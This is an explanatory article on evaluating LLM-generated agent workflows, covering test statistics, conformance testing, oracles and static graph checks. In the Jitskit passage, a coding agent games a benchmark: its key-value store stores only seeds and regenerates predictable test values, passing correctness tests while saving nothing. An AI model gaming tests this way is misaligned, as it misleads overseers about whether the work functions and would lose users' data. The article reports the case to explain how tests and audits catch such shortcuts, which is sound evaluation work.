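# Black-box and white-box evaluation of agent workflows written by language models

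## What a generated workflow is and the two ways to judge it

An agent workflow is a program, or an executable graph, whose steps call tools and language models in a set order to carry out a recurring task. Typical tasks are handling a refund request, diagnosing a network fault or moving a meeting. Engineers used to write these workflows by hand, but language models now write them too, sometimes from a one-sentence request and sometimes from a record of how the task was done before. There are two ways to judge whether a generated workflow works. Black-box evaluation means running it and checking the output, while white-box evaluation means reading the workflow itself or the record of the steps it took.

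### Tool calls, agents, workflows and builders

A language model by itself only produces text. To look something up or change a record, it needs a tool call. The developer gives the model a list of functions, such as searching the orders database or sending a payment, with the arguments each one takes. To use one, the model writes the function's name and arguments in a structured block in its reply, and ordinary software runs the function and passes the result back.

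An agent is a model in a loop of such calls. After each result, the model chooses the next call, until it marks the task as finished or reaches a turn limit. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* makes the usual distinction between agents, where the model directs its own process, and workflows, where "predefined code paths" connect the models and the tools.

Suppose a shop refunds items if the customer bought them within the last 30 days and returns them in good condition. A workflow for this could have six steps in sequence: look up the order, check the purchase date, check the item's condition, compute the refund, issue it, and notify the customer. If either check fails, the workflow stops, returns "not eligible" and issues no refund. An agent with the same tools might complete all six steps in one run but skip the date check in another. The workflow may still contain a model call. For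 example, the condition check could send the customer's photographs to a model and ask for one of two labels. The surrounding code then determines what happens for each label.

*From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a workflow as a set of nodes (the steps) and edges that carry control or data from one step to the next. Some systems write the graph as ordinary code, others as JSON or YAML (two plain-text formats for structured data) or in a special graph language. A fixed workflow can include a branch such as "if the lookup fails, try once more", because its author wrote the branch in advance.

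The builder is the language model or coding agent that writes the workflow. *RobustFlow* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function, w = G_θ(q; A). The builder G, with trained parameters θ, takes a request q and a set A of components it may call, and returns a workflow w. The paper also scores, from 0 to 1, how well a workflow's steps and dependencies are preserved when the builder gets the same request again or a paraphrase of it. Of two existing builders, AFlow averaged 0.60 with the wording unchanged and 0.49 after a paraphrase, and ScoreFlow averaged 0.81 and 0.73. These scores measure only the workflow's shape, so a builder that produces a different graph every time may still produce a working one every time.

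A builder can also start from traces of earlier runs instead of a request. A trace records the steps of one run, the tools used, and their arguments and results. In *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) gave their builder traces of an agent that had already done the task successfully, with no description of the task. The builder turned these into a graph with three kinds of node: code and tool calls, choices a model makes from a declared list of candidates, and free text from a model. For one task, deleting songs from before or after a given year from a simulated music account, the finished workflow had 13 nodes and no model calls.

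### Why companies want a fixed procedure

The most obvious reason to use a workflow instead of an agent is cost, because with an agent the company pays for the same reasoning at every run. García-Carrasco and colleagues compared their workflows with the original agent on 30 test cases from three everyday tasks. The workflows solved all 30 and the agent solved 29, which is no real difference at this sample size, but the median workflow run cost 98 times less and took 0.6 seconds instead of 46. A workflow is built once and recovers its upfront cost after C/(a − r) runs, where C is the cost of the traces and the build, a is the cost of an agent run, and r is the cost of a workflow run. For a task that follows musicians of a given genre, C was $0.110, a was $0.002247, and r was $0.000023, so the workflow broke even after 50 runs. The workflows for the other two tasks broke even after 41 and 31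 runs.

*Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) puts the break-even at about 17 transactions on a function-calling benchmark. It counts tokens, the units of text that a model processes, and compares against one model call per transaction instead of a whole agent loop, so the two thresholds do not measure quite the same thing. Both are low for a job that recurs every day.

Generating the workflow is also cheap. In *Evaluating LLM Trade-offs for Enterprise Automation*, Wrenn, Raykov and colleagues (2026) had six models build workflows on an IBM production platform. They ran each model eight times on each of 29 IT scenarios with each of two generation pipelines, for a total of 2,784 runs. A workflow cost between $0.008 and $0.20 to generate. At those prices a company can afford to generate many candidates, and checking them probably becomes the larger expense.

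Besides cost, another motive for fixing a workflow in advance is to make it easier to check. Trooskens and colleagues, whose main interest is healthcare, argue that many business processes "require intelligence to design but not to execute repeatedly", and that with fixed code an auditor can trace every decision in the control flow to a particular line. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *FlowMind* that an agent can complete a task once without producing a process that others can reproduce, debug or audit. People can also review a fixed workflow before it runs. García-Carrasco and colleagues use graphs in which a reviewer can see every route and count the model calls in advance, though they add that this does not make the workflow correct.

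*Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a system at Microsoft Azure Networking that handles tens of thousands of network incidents a month. An agent investigates each new kind of incident, and the system turns procedures that keep succeeding into workflows in stages. The last stage, which removes the model, requires at least 50 successful runs and a human review of the logic. Over eight months, the share of runs that used no model rose from zero to about 45 percent, and the agent cost per incident fell by more than 70 percent while the number of incidents roughly doubled. The results come from one organization without a control group, so other changes over those months may account for part of the saving. Malik also reports a predictable failure in which a firmware update changed the format of a command's output and broke the fixed parser. The system had to put a model back into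 that workflow until the new format was familiar.

A preference for control also appears more widely. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed practitioners about 86 deployed systems and found that 68 percent execute at most ten steps before a person intervenes. They interpret this as deliberately giving up capability for control. The data come from April to November 2025 and cover agents in general, so they are better evidence of what companies wanted then than of how many workflows were written by a model.

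### The artifact and its runs

An evaluator can judge either the artifact or a run of it, and the two are easy to confuse. The artifact is the graph or code that the builder delivers. It exists before anyone runs it and stays the same from case to case. A run applies the artifact to a particular input and produces a trace, an output (such as a message to the customer) and changed records in whatever systems the workflow touched. Yue and colleagues make the same distinction but add a layer between the two, the "realized graph", which is the part of the structure that a given run actually used. For a refused refund, that would be the first two or three steps of the chain.

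An agent's output may not match the records it changed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that tells the user "Your flight has been booked"; the outcome that matters is whether the database holds a reservation. Conversely, in one of García-Carrasco and colleagues' test cases, the agent set the right alarm to the right time and disabled the others, as the user had asked, but returned "22:30" when the task expected an empty answer. The benchmark counted this as a failure, though a test of the final state alone would have passed it.

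A workflow is functionally correct if it produces the required result for every valid input, whatever steps it takes. Correctness is therefore a property of the workflow itself, while each test shows only the result of one run. If a workflow refunds ten orders correctly, concluding that it will handle the next thousand correctly requires a further argument.

Repeating each case also matters if the workflow calls a model, because the same input can then give different results. The usual measure is pass^k, the probability that k independent runs of the same case all succeed. In Anthropic's example, a system that succeeds 75 percent of the time passes three runs in a row only about 42 percent of the time (0.75³). A workflow made only of deterministic code gives the same result whenever the input and data are the same, so repeating a case adds no information.

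### Judging from outside and from inside

Black-box evaluation checks only the results of a workflow, meaning its final answer, the final state of the records, or both. Liu and colleagues use a strict form of it in their benchmark, FlowBench. They run the generated workflow on a set of concrete cases, compare each output with a known answer, and count the workflow as correct only if every output matches exactly. They do not evaluate the order of the steps or the choice of tools.

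Such a test is most useful on held-out cases, which are inputs the builder never saw while building the workflow. García-Carrasco and colleagues removed their held-out cases from the builder's workspace, because a builder with access could have written the expected answers into the code. In an earlier experiment, the builder had reconstructed the musicians it had seen in the traces, run its workflow against that copy and reported success, but the test wasn't independent because the builder had made both the workflow and the copy.

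White-box evaluation examines a workflow's internals and takes two forms. Static inspection examines the graph or code before any run. For the refund workflow, an inspector could ask whether every path that ends in a payment passes through the date check. This covers all paths, including those that no test has exercised. Trace inspection examines the record of one run afterwards, including what the tools returned. It could establish that yesterday's run on a certain order called the date check with the correct date and got the answer "within 30 days".

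White-box evaluation often uses a reference workflow, which the evaluators have already accepted as correct (papers also call it "golden"). In a version that Liu and colleagues describe, a strong model writes the reference from a known solution, and the evaluator compares the two graphs by their nodes and branches, their behavior at each decision, and the set of paths through them. A structural match is a score for how closely a workflow's steps and connections resemble those of the reference. White-box evaluation does not depend on such a score. For example, an evaluator can check the rule "no payment without a date check" without a reference workflow, and the builder remains free to arrange everything else. An objection to structural match therefore does not necessarily apply to white-box evaluation in general.

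In practice, evaluations mix the two methods. A grader decides pass or fail, and can be an exact-match rule, a test script, a check of the final state, or a model acting as judge. Anthropic's article includes a sample set of graders for a support agent that handles a refund. One checks that the final state shows the ticket resolved and the refund processed. Another checks the trace for three required tool calls, which verify the customer's identity, issue a refund of at most $100, and send a confirmation. The set also includes a limit of ten turns and a model that judges whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution.

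The same article advises against tests that require particular tool calls in a particular order, because they proved too rigid, and says it is often better to grade the result than the path. The sample suggests why a test might still require a particular call. An agent could skip the identity check, resolve the ticket and process the refund, and still pass the state check.

### Two variants of the refund workflow

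Suppose the shop accepts the six-step chain as its reference and asks a builder for a workflow that does the same job. The builder returns two variants. Variant A checks the condition before the date and merges computing the refund with issuing it. Both checks only read data, and failing either one leads to the same refusal, so swapping them changes nothing for the customer or in the accounts. Variant B leaves out the date check. The table gives the result for an item in good condition.

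| Workflow | Steps in order | Bought last week | Bought last year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | look up order, check date, check condition, compute refund, issue refund, notify | refund | refusal |
| Variant A | look up order, check condition, check date, compute and issue refund, notify | refund | refusal |
| Variant B | look up order, check condition, compute refund, issue refund, notify | refund | refund (wrong) |

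Both variants have counterparts in real experiments. García-Carrasco and colleagues had their builder compile each of three tasks three times from the same traces. The three workflows for the musician task had 20, 15 and 19 nodes, and some of the nine workflows used a model for steps that others did in code. All nine still solved all ten of their held-out cases, so they match variant A as far as ten cases can show. When the builder got only a single trace, the song workflow solved two of ten held-out cases and the alarm workflow four. The builder had seen only one kind of request, such as one comparison with one year, and treated it as the whole procedure. Like variant B, those workflows could handle the case the builder had seen but failed on cases that differed in a way it had not seen.

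Either way of judging the refund variants can miss the fault in B. An evaluator who runs both variants only on recent orders gets identical refunds and passes both. One who compares them with the reference step by step finds that B keeps five of the six original steps in order, while A swaps two and combines two, so the faulty workflow looks closer to the reference. Testing a late order or looking for the missing check would expose B, but the evaluator must already have thought of the date. The table makes the error easy to see here, but real workflows have more conditions and come without a table that marks the error. The evaluator therefore needs to know which method can tell A from B, and how much confidence its result deserves.

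## What passing tests prove

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. One wrong refund proves that the refund workflow has a defect. Passing tests can still support the weaker claim that the workflow rarely fails, which is often sufficient in practice. How low a failure rate they can support depends on how many cases the evaluator ran and how the evaluator picked them.

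### A bound on the failure rate

Suppose a workflow fails on a fraction p of the cases it meets in real use, and an evaluator tests it on n cases drawn independently and at random from that use. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After n passes and no failure, the evaluator can state with 95 percent confidence that the workflow's failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The 95 percent describes the method, since any workflow with a higher failure rate would pass all n tests less than one time in 20. It does not mean that this workflow has a 95 percent chance of having a failure rate below the bound, because that chance also depends on how reliable the builder's workflows usually are.

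| Tests passed, none failed | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A workflow that passes three tests may therefore still fail more often than it works. Workflow benchmarks typically run only a few cases per workflow, which puts them in the top rows of the table. They can still compare builders, because they average over many workflows, but a pass is weak evidence that any single workflow is reliable. Each of García-Carrasco and colleagues' workflows passed ten held-out cases. Even if those cases were random draws from real use, the upper bound on each workflow's failure rate would be 26 percent. Malik's threshold of 50 successful runs lowers the bound to 5.8 percent if no run failed along the way.

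For larger n the bound is close to 3/n, known as the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to safety tests of AI models, where a failure is a harmful reply. Kaur also asks how far a clean result should shift belief between two specific failure rates. With no failures in 520 tests, the odds move by a factor of about 14 in favor of a rate of 0.5 percent over 1 percent. For rates of 0.05 and 0.1 percent, the factor is only 1.3, because few failures would be expected at either rate. Even one failure in 520 tests favors 0.5 percent over 1 percent, since about five would be expected at the higher rate. So Dijkstra's asymmetry applies to whether a defect exists, but not to how often it causes a failure.

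Choosing between two workflows that both work most of the time takes even more runs. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) examines a comparable choice between actions an agent can take after an error. When the success rates differed by 40 percentage points, 128 runs per action were enough to certify the best one in 98 percent of attempts. When they differed by 6 points, even 512 runs per action were almost never enough.

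The bound holds only if the test cases are drawn at random from real use. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025), which computes similar bounds for agents that choose among tools, states each bound for a declared distribution of inputs. A bound based on orders from March may not hold in January, when customers return gifts that someone else bought.

For passing tests to be good evidence, they must also have played no part in choosing the workflow. Suppose a builder writes 100 workflows that each fail on 45 percent of cases. Each has about a 5 percent chance of passing five random tests, so about five will pass by luck. A builder that delivers the first one to pass will deliver a bad workflow. At the prices Wrenn and colleagues measured, 100 attempts cost at most $20. The remedy is to test the workflow on fresh held-out cases once the builder has finished, and not to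 let the builder try again on the same cases.

### Very low failure rates

An evaluator needs about 30,000 passes in a row to show a failure rate below 0.01 percent. In a 1993 article on life-critical software, Ricky Butler and George Finelli considered much stricter requirements, such as one failure per billion hours of flight. That is about 114,000 years, so no one can establish such a rate by running the system and waiting.

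Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year with a Bayesian argument. If the only evidence about a system is that it has run for t hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failure is about one half. For test cases, if every failure rate between 0 and 100 percent was equally likely beforehand, then after n passes the next m cases will all pass with probability (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). For a workflow that has refunded ten orders correctly, this gives 52 percent for the next ten and about 1 percent for the next thousand. An evaluator with good reason to trust the builder would arrive at a higher figure, but the extra confidence would come from that reason, not from the ten tests.

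Few business workflows need the reliability of an aircraft. A shop that handles 1,000 refunds a month may accept ten errors if it can correct them, and 299 passes would support an error rate that low. If one error could empty an account, testing alone probably won't be enough.

### Random cases and chosen cases

Random testing is also a poor way to find a particular defect. Variant B of the refund workflow, which leaves out the date check, fails only on late orders. If 10 percent of orders are late but otherwise eligible for a refund, the probability that five random tests all miss the defect is 0.9^5, or 59 percent. It takes 29 tests to bring that probability below 5 percent.

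An evaluator who has read the refund policy needs only one test, on an order from 31 days ago, to catch a workflow that doesn't check the 30-day limit. Adding an order from exactly 30 days ago would also catch a workflow that has the check but excludes the last day. Software testers call this method boundary value analysis. They pick inputs on either side of each limit because a wrong or missing condition shows up there.

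The statistical bound no longer holds when the evaluator picks cases because they look risky. Those cases don't represent real use, so (1 − p)^n no longer gives the probability that all n tests pass. Suppose a workflow fails on every order paid with a gift card, and the evaluator runs 59 tests around its date rule. All 59 could pass, even if a third of customers pay with gift cards. An evaluator who wants both kinds of evidence therefore has to keep two sets of cases and report their results separately.

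Choosing boundary cases is harder when the evaluator doesn't have the policy. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentEval, which tests customer-service agents that it can reach only through chat. It looks for points where the agent must check something before going on, such as asking for confirmation before a cancellation. For most of the agents, AgentEval first holds 12 conversations of up to six turns. A language model then labels each turn with an activity, and AgentEval builds a graph that links activities that followed one another. For each activity, it writes tests that lead the conversation to that point and then change one thing, for example by asking for a cancellation before anyone has looked up the booking. A separate model marks each test as passed or failed from the transcript alone.

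AgentEval was tested on four customer-service agents from the τ³-bench benchmark, which serve an airline, a shop, a telecom company and a bank. An auditor model that could read the agents' source code and tool calls scored it. With at most 50 boundary tests per agent, AgentEval covered 39 to 46 different boundaries on average. It covered 2 to 7 fewer when the test writer got the graph only as a text summary, without specific points to target. False alarms occurred in 3 to 7 percent of the runs in which the agent had behaved correctly.

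The tests also exposed real errors. The airline agent canceled an $8,872 booking without asking for confirmation, and the customer withdrew the request in the next message. The bank agent closed a credit-card account while a replacement card was in transit, even though its own search had returned the rule that forbids this. In five repetitions on all four agents, totaling at most 1,000 runs, the researchers confirmed by hand that 43 boundary runs revealed a fault. Customers won't necessarily encounter errors at this rate of about 4 percent, because the tests target moments that may be rare in ordinary conversations.

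Because these agents contain few real faults, Lin and colleagues also planted some. When they changed a rule in an agent's instructions, AgentEval caught an average of 28 of 32 altered agents. When they made a tool return or store wrong data, it caught only 17 of 29. In the shop, the agent often worked out the correct value from context or handed the customer to a person, so the transcript looked fine. The researchers planted only faults that could show up in the chat. The faults a black-box test can find depend on how much of the agent's external behavior the evaluator observes. If a tool silently changes the amount of a refund and the agent still reports the right amount, no test based only on the conversation can detect it, but a black-box test that also checks the final state of the records could.

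### Repeated runs of the same case

The measure pass^k, which requires all k runs of a case to succeed, is easily confused with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k equals p^k (*Beyond pass@1*, 2026). At p = 0.9, pass@4 is 0.9999 but pass^4 is about 0.66.

The right measure depends on whether anyone can discard the failures. If a builder writes four workflows for the same request and a reliable test then picks out one that works, pass@4 is the right measure of the builder. When a refund workflow in operation pays the wrong customer, nobody can discard that run, so the workflow's owner should look at pass^k. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, which can serve as builders, pass@3 scores are two to three times as high as pass^3 scores.

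To estimate pass^k, evaluators run each case n times, with n at least as large as k, and count the successes c. *WRIT* (2026) gives the usual formula, C(c, k)/C(n, k), averaged over all cases. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, so the ratio is the share of groups of k runs that contain only successes. A case that succeeds in 18 of 20 runs has an estimated pass^4 of 3,060/4,845, or 0.63. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power would give 0.66, and this method overestimates pass^4 slightly on average.

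The formula p^k applies to a single case and can mislead badly when applied to an average over many cases. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, 20 times each. They reset the records before every attempt and checked the final state after it. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average success rate, 66.5 percent. If it had that same chance of success on every task, it would complete almost none of them 20 times in a row (0.665^20 is about 0.0003). It actually succeeded all 20 times on 47.5 percent of the tasks, so its success rate on the rest averaged about 36 percent.

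| Model | Average success rate | At least one success in 20 | All 20 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | not given here | 47.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% |

By contrast, Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model with downloadable weights, completed most tasks at least once but few of them every time. An evaluator who ran each task once would see a 15-point gap between the two models but miss most of the difference in reliability. These results are for agents. A fixed workflow with one or two model calls has fewer places where runs can diverge, but the same measures apply to it.

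Repeated runs also don't count as additional cases in the confidence bound. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) points out that five attempts at the same booking tend to succeed or fail together, because the difficulty lies mostly in the task. Twenty cases with five runs each therefore provide less evidence than 100 separate cases, and for a workflow without model calls they provide only as much as 20 cases run once. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore separates variation between runs from variation between tasks when computing a score's uncertainty.

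### When finite tests amount to a proof

Under a strong assumption about finite state machines, a finite set of tests can show that a program has no bugs, which Dijkstra ruled out for programs in general. A finite state machine is always in one of a fixed number of internal states, and each input produces an output and moves it to the next state. One can model a simple refund workflow this way, with states such as "order found" and "date checked".

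Edward Moore showed in 1956 that for any finite experiment on a machine, there is another machine that gives the same answers throughout the experiment and differs later. For example, a workflow with a hidden counter could process 1,000 refunds correctly and pay double from then on. An evaluator who stops after 1,000 tests cannot distinguish it from a correct workflow. But counting requires states, so a limit on the number of states also limits how long a fault can stay hidden.

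M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Tsun Chow in 1978 independently turned this idea into a test procedure, now called the W-method. It starts from a specification that is itself a state machine. For each state of the specification, the tests bring the machine under test to the corresponding point, try every possible input, and then apply a set of input sequences chosen so that any two states of the specification give different outputs on at least one of them. If the machine passes and has no more states than the specification, it gives the same output as the specification on every possible input sequence. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) emphasizes that the number of tests is only polynomial in the size of the specification, even though there are infinitely many such sequences. The guarantee covers only behavior, so a workflow like variant A could pass even though its steps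 differ from the reference.

If the machine under test may have more states than the specification, the tests must also try every sequence of inputs that could lead into the extra states. With S states in the specification, I possible inputs and e extra states, the number of tests grows in proportion to S² · I^(e+1), according to *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022). For six states and four inputs, this expression is 144 with no extra states, about 147,000 with five and about 151 million with ten.

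An outside evaluator rarely has a good limit on e. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) notes that every additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double its number of states, so one unnecessary variable of this kind in a generated workflow could turn six states into twelve. An evaluator could get a better limit by reading the code, but the method would then no longer be purely black-box. The theorem also requires deterministic behavior, which excludes most workflows that call a model.

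Doron Peled, Moshe Vardi and Mihalis Yannakakis extended the approach in 1999 to cases where there is no complete specification, only a rule that the system must obey. In their method, called black-box checking, the evaluator learns a model of the system from its responses, checks whether that model obeys the rule, and runs tests to see whether the model is accurate. The rule could be that no payment follows a refusal, as long as the evaluator can see both from outside. The method also needs a limit on the number of states, and in the worst case the number of tests is again exponential.

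### Reconstructing a workflow from its outputs

In *AgentXRay*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pursue a more modest goal. Their system uses pairs of inputs and outputs from a hidden workflow to try to construct a readable one that produces similar outputs. It builds chains of steps, each combining a role, a model, a style of reasoning and possibly some tools. A search procedure runs candidate chains, compares their outputs with those of the hidden workflow, and spends more of its budget on chains that score well.

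The researchers applied AgentXRay to five systems, including the software-writing system ChatDev and the assistants ChatGPT and Gemini. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and mainly measures how similar two pieces of output code are in interface, logic and naming. AgentXRay averaged 0.426, while the workflow builder AFlow averaged 0.339 on the same task. The score doesn't require running the code, so it doesn't establish that the outputs work equally well. In a check on 30 pairs of outputs, it correlated moderately (0.61) with human ratings of similarity.

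For the 3D-modeling tasks, three configurations of AgentXRay produced chains of two, six and nine steps, with scores of 0.362, 0.318 and 0.332. Chains of very different lengths came about equally close to the same outputs. At this level of similarity, comparing outputs, as black-box evaluation does, reveals little about how many steps the original workflow took, let alone which ones. Shi and colleagues aim to match the final outputs and do not claim to recover the hidden internals. Their chains also cannot represent steps that run in parallel. The reconstruction is therefore not a reliable way to find out whether the original workflow contains a particular step, such as a date check.

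### Knowing the right answer

All of these methods need a way to tell whether a result is correct. Software testers call this an oracle, and they call the difficulty of obtaining one the oracle problem. Elaine Weyuker described the problem in 1982, calling a program "non-testable" if no oracle exists or if checking the output is impractically hard. Earl Barr and colleagues surveyed the research on it in 2015.

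The oracle, meaning the source of correct answers, often limits how many tests a generated workflow can have. At the cost García-Carrasco and colleagues measured for their musician workflow, 30,000 runs would cost about 70 cents. But each of the 30,000 cases would still need a correct answer to check against, and having a person determine those answers would cost far more than the runs.

One substitute is a second, independent implementation of the same task. The evaluator runs both and investigates every disagreement. For a compiled workflow, the original agent could serve as the second implementation, but it isn't really independent of the workflow. If the agent misread "30 days" as 30 working days, the workflow built from its traces probably contains the same mistake, and their outputs will match.

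Another substitute, metamorphic testing, compares the results for related inputs without needing the right answer for either. In the refund case, returning the same item a week earlier should never turn a refund into a refusal. A workflow that breaks this rule has a defect. Variant B follows the rule because it never refuses a return for being late, so this test would not expose the missing check.

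Lin and colleagues also faced the oracle problem. Some of AgentEval's tests take their expected values, such as prices, from what the agent said in earlier conversations. If the agent quoted a wrong price then, the test treats that price as correct. Such a test can show that an updated agent behaves differently from the old one, but not which is right. Faults in the grader can also cause errors, even when the right answer is known.

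### A database that stored nothing

A workflow can also give the right answer on every test because its builder exploited a difference between the tests and real use. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes an example involving key-value stores, which are simple databases that save a value under a key and return it on request. The paper's system, Jitskit, has coding agents write such a store, test it and improve it over many rounds.

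After about 12 rounds without progress, Jitskit reported that the store had become roughly six times faster. The agent had noticed that the benchmark generated each test value by a fixed formula from the key and a small number called a seed. Its new version kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value whenever a test read it. The results matched the expected ones exactly, so the store passed its correctness tests without saving any of the values. In real use, where values don't follow a formula, it would have lost the customers' data.

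More tests of the same kind would not have helped, because their values would have come from the same formula. They would have tightened the confidence bound on a failure rate that applied only to the benchmark. The researchers recommend values with hidden randomness that the program cannot reconstruct, and tests that restart the store or limit its memory.

Ion Stoica, one of the researchers, told the story at a conference this year, as Lorica (2026) reports in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, uses it to distinguish several ways in which a passing test can mislead. The requirement gap arises when the written requirements leave out something that people care about. Nobody had written that the store must keep the values it receives, because it seemed too obvious. The model gap is the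 difference between the test environment and the real one, which in this case was that the test values were predictable. The evaluation gap arises when a program violates the written requirements under the assumed conditions but the tests don't cover the case.

The statistical bound, the W-method and formal proof address only the evaluation gap, though a formal proof can close it completely. Krentsel and colleagues argue that in open and changing environments, no one can generally certify that the other two gaps are closed. People discover some of their requirements only when they see a result they dislike. In the paper's example, an agent processes the first large refund before someone realizes that such refunds need human approval. The environment can also change after the test, as it did in Malik's case when the firmware update broke a parser.

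Their counterexample is a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. It has only 65,536 possible input pairs, and arithmetic determines the right answer for each. If every pair passes, the addition is correct, though the circuit could still be too slow or overheat. Parts of a workflow can be similarly small. If a step chooses an action using only three yes-or-no facts, an evaluator can test all eight combinations.

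The test results did not reveal the shortcut in the key-value store. A person found the size of the improvement surprising, read the code, and saw that the function for reading values contained a random-number generator. Liu, Krentsel and colleagues have since given Jitskit an auditor, a language model that checks the code for such shortcuts every few rounds and writes new tests to catch the ones it finds.

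## What inspecting a workflow can prove

Tests with unpredictable values could have exposed the fake key-value store, but other faults never show up in the results. Suppose the shop requires a manager to approve every refund over $500 before it is paid. One workflow asks for approval and then pays, while another pays first and asks afterwards. As long as the manager always says yes, customers get the same money and message from both workflows, so no number of tests on those results can distinguish them.

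### Which properties outputs can settle

Outputs alone can certify a property only if any two workflows with the same input-output behavior agree on it. Let O(w) stand for everything an evaluator can observe of workflow w across all possible inputs, and P(w) for whether w has the property. The condition is then

if O(w) = O(w′), then P(w) = P(w′).

If the condition fails, there are two workflows with identical outputs, only one of which has the property. Any method based only on outputs must give the same result for both, so it is wrong about one of them. Even when the condition holds, finite testing still has limits.

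| Property | Can outputs settle it? | What the evaluator would also have to observe |
|---|---|---|
| The refund amount is correct | yes | nothing |
| A manager approved before the payment | no | the times of approvals and payments |
| The workflow read only the customer data it needed | no | the database's access log |
| A run costs less than one cent | no | the bill for model and tool calls |

How much an evaluator can check without opening the workflow depends on what counts as an output. If the payment and approval logs count, the evaluator can check which event came first. But the logs cover only past runs, and the next order may follow a different branch.

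The wording of a requirement also affects whether tests can address it. Tests can address "refuses every late order" because it describes behavior, whereas "contains a date check" describes the workflow's internals. A workflow could meet the first requirement without meeting the second, for example if its lookup tool returns only orders from the last 30 days.

### Checking every path at once

A static inspection starts by extracting the workflow's graph. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this for four frameworks (software libraries for building agents and workflows), including LangGraph and CrewAI. LangGraph developers declare each step and connection, so the tool can read them directly, while CrewAI developers list tasks and choose a sequential or hierarchical process, so the tool has to work out the connections. In both cases, the result is a graph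 in which each node has a type, such as tool call, model call, router (a step that picks a branch) or human approval.

The basic checks are simple searches. The tool starts at the entry, follows every connection, and marks each step it reaches. An exit without a mark is unreachable. A second search runs backward from the exits, and any step marked only by the first search can't lead to an exit. A dead end is a step that has no outgoing connection and isn't an exit. In the paper's example, a developer adds a drafting step for normal-priority emails but forgets to connect it to the sending step, so those emails silently stop there. The tool reports the whole path to the dead end.

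Missing exits can be expensive. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which agents in a workflow kept calling each other and one run cost $47,000. In the paper's reconstruction, an analysis step passes its result to a verification step, which always passes it back. The backward search would show that neither step leads to an exit.

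To check the rule "no path reaches payment without the date check", an evaluator deletes the date check and its connections from the graph, then searches again from the entry. If the search still reaches the payment, some path bypasses the check. In the reference refund workflow and in variant A, the search no longer reaches the payment after the deletion. Variant B has no date check to delete, and the search goes from the order lookup through the condition check to the payment. The evaluator can therefore distinguish A from B without running either. Xavier and colleagues use the same method to test whether a sensitive tool is reachable without human approval.

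To catch a workflow that calls the date check but ignores the answer, the evaluator deletes only the connection for "within 30 days". If the payment is still reachable, the workflow can pay after the check has found that the order is outside the 30 days. Deleting the whole date-check step would miss this error.

Some rules also depend on how many steps lie between two events. One of the paper's policies requires a workflow that fetches personal data to anonymize it within three steps. Agentproof checks this with a small state machine that counts the steps since the fetch and enters a "violated" state if the data isn't anonymized in time. It then searches over pairs of a workflow step and a state of the machine. The number of pairs is finite (at most 60 for a workflow with 12 steps and a machine with five states), so the search always finishes, even if the workflow contains loops.

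A pass proves that no path in the graph breaks the rule. A failure is weaker evidence, because the graph may contain paths that no input can take. Tests have the reverse asymmetry, as Dijkstra pointed out, because they can show that bugs are present but not that they are absent. For example, a workflow might skip the date check for orders it has already refused, and later pay only orders it hasn't refused. The graph still shows a path from the skipped check to the payment, although no order can take it. Xavier and colleagues have not measured how often such false alarms occur.

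### How many defects these checks find

Agentproof's main evaluation used 18 workflows of 5 to 12 steps, which the researchers wrote with known mistakes deliberately included. Five had structural defects such as dead ends, and ten had no human approval step, though some of those ten did low-risk jobs that arguably didn't need one. The paper warns that these rates show what the tool can detect on a targeted benchmark, not how common the defects are in production. A comparison with ten random runs of each workflow is more useful, because the static check found a missing review after an email draft that the random runs had not exposed. The structural checks are also fast, taking about a tenth of a second on a graph of 5,000 steps.

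Xavier and colleagues also compare their tool with runtime guardrails, filters that check model outputs or tool calls while an agent runs. They describe three scenarios but do not measure detection rates. In one, a model writes a toxic reply, which a guardrail can catch and a static check of the workflow graph cannot. The other two are an unreachable exit in a rarely used branch and a path around a required approval. The static check finds both before deployment, but a guardrail can detect them only if a run takes the faulty path. The comparison is probably right, because it follows from how the methods work, but it does not show how many failures each would prevent.

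A practical weakness is that the tool recognizes human approval in LangGraph workflows by looking for "human" in a step's name. When a language model writes the workflow, it also chooses the step names. The tool would miss an approval step called "manager_signoff", and it would presumably count a model call named "human_review" as human approval.

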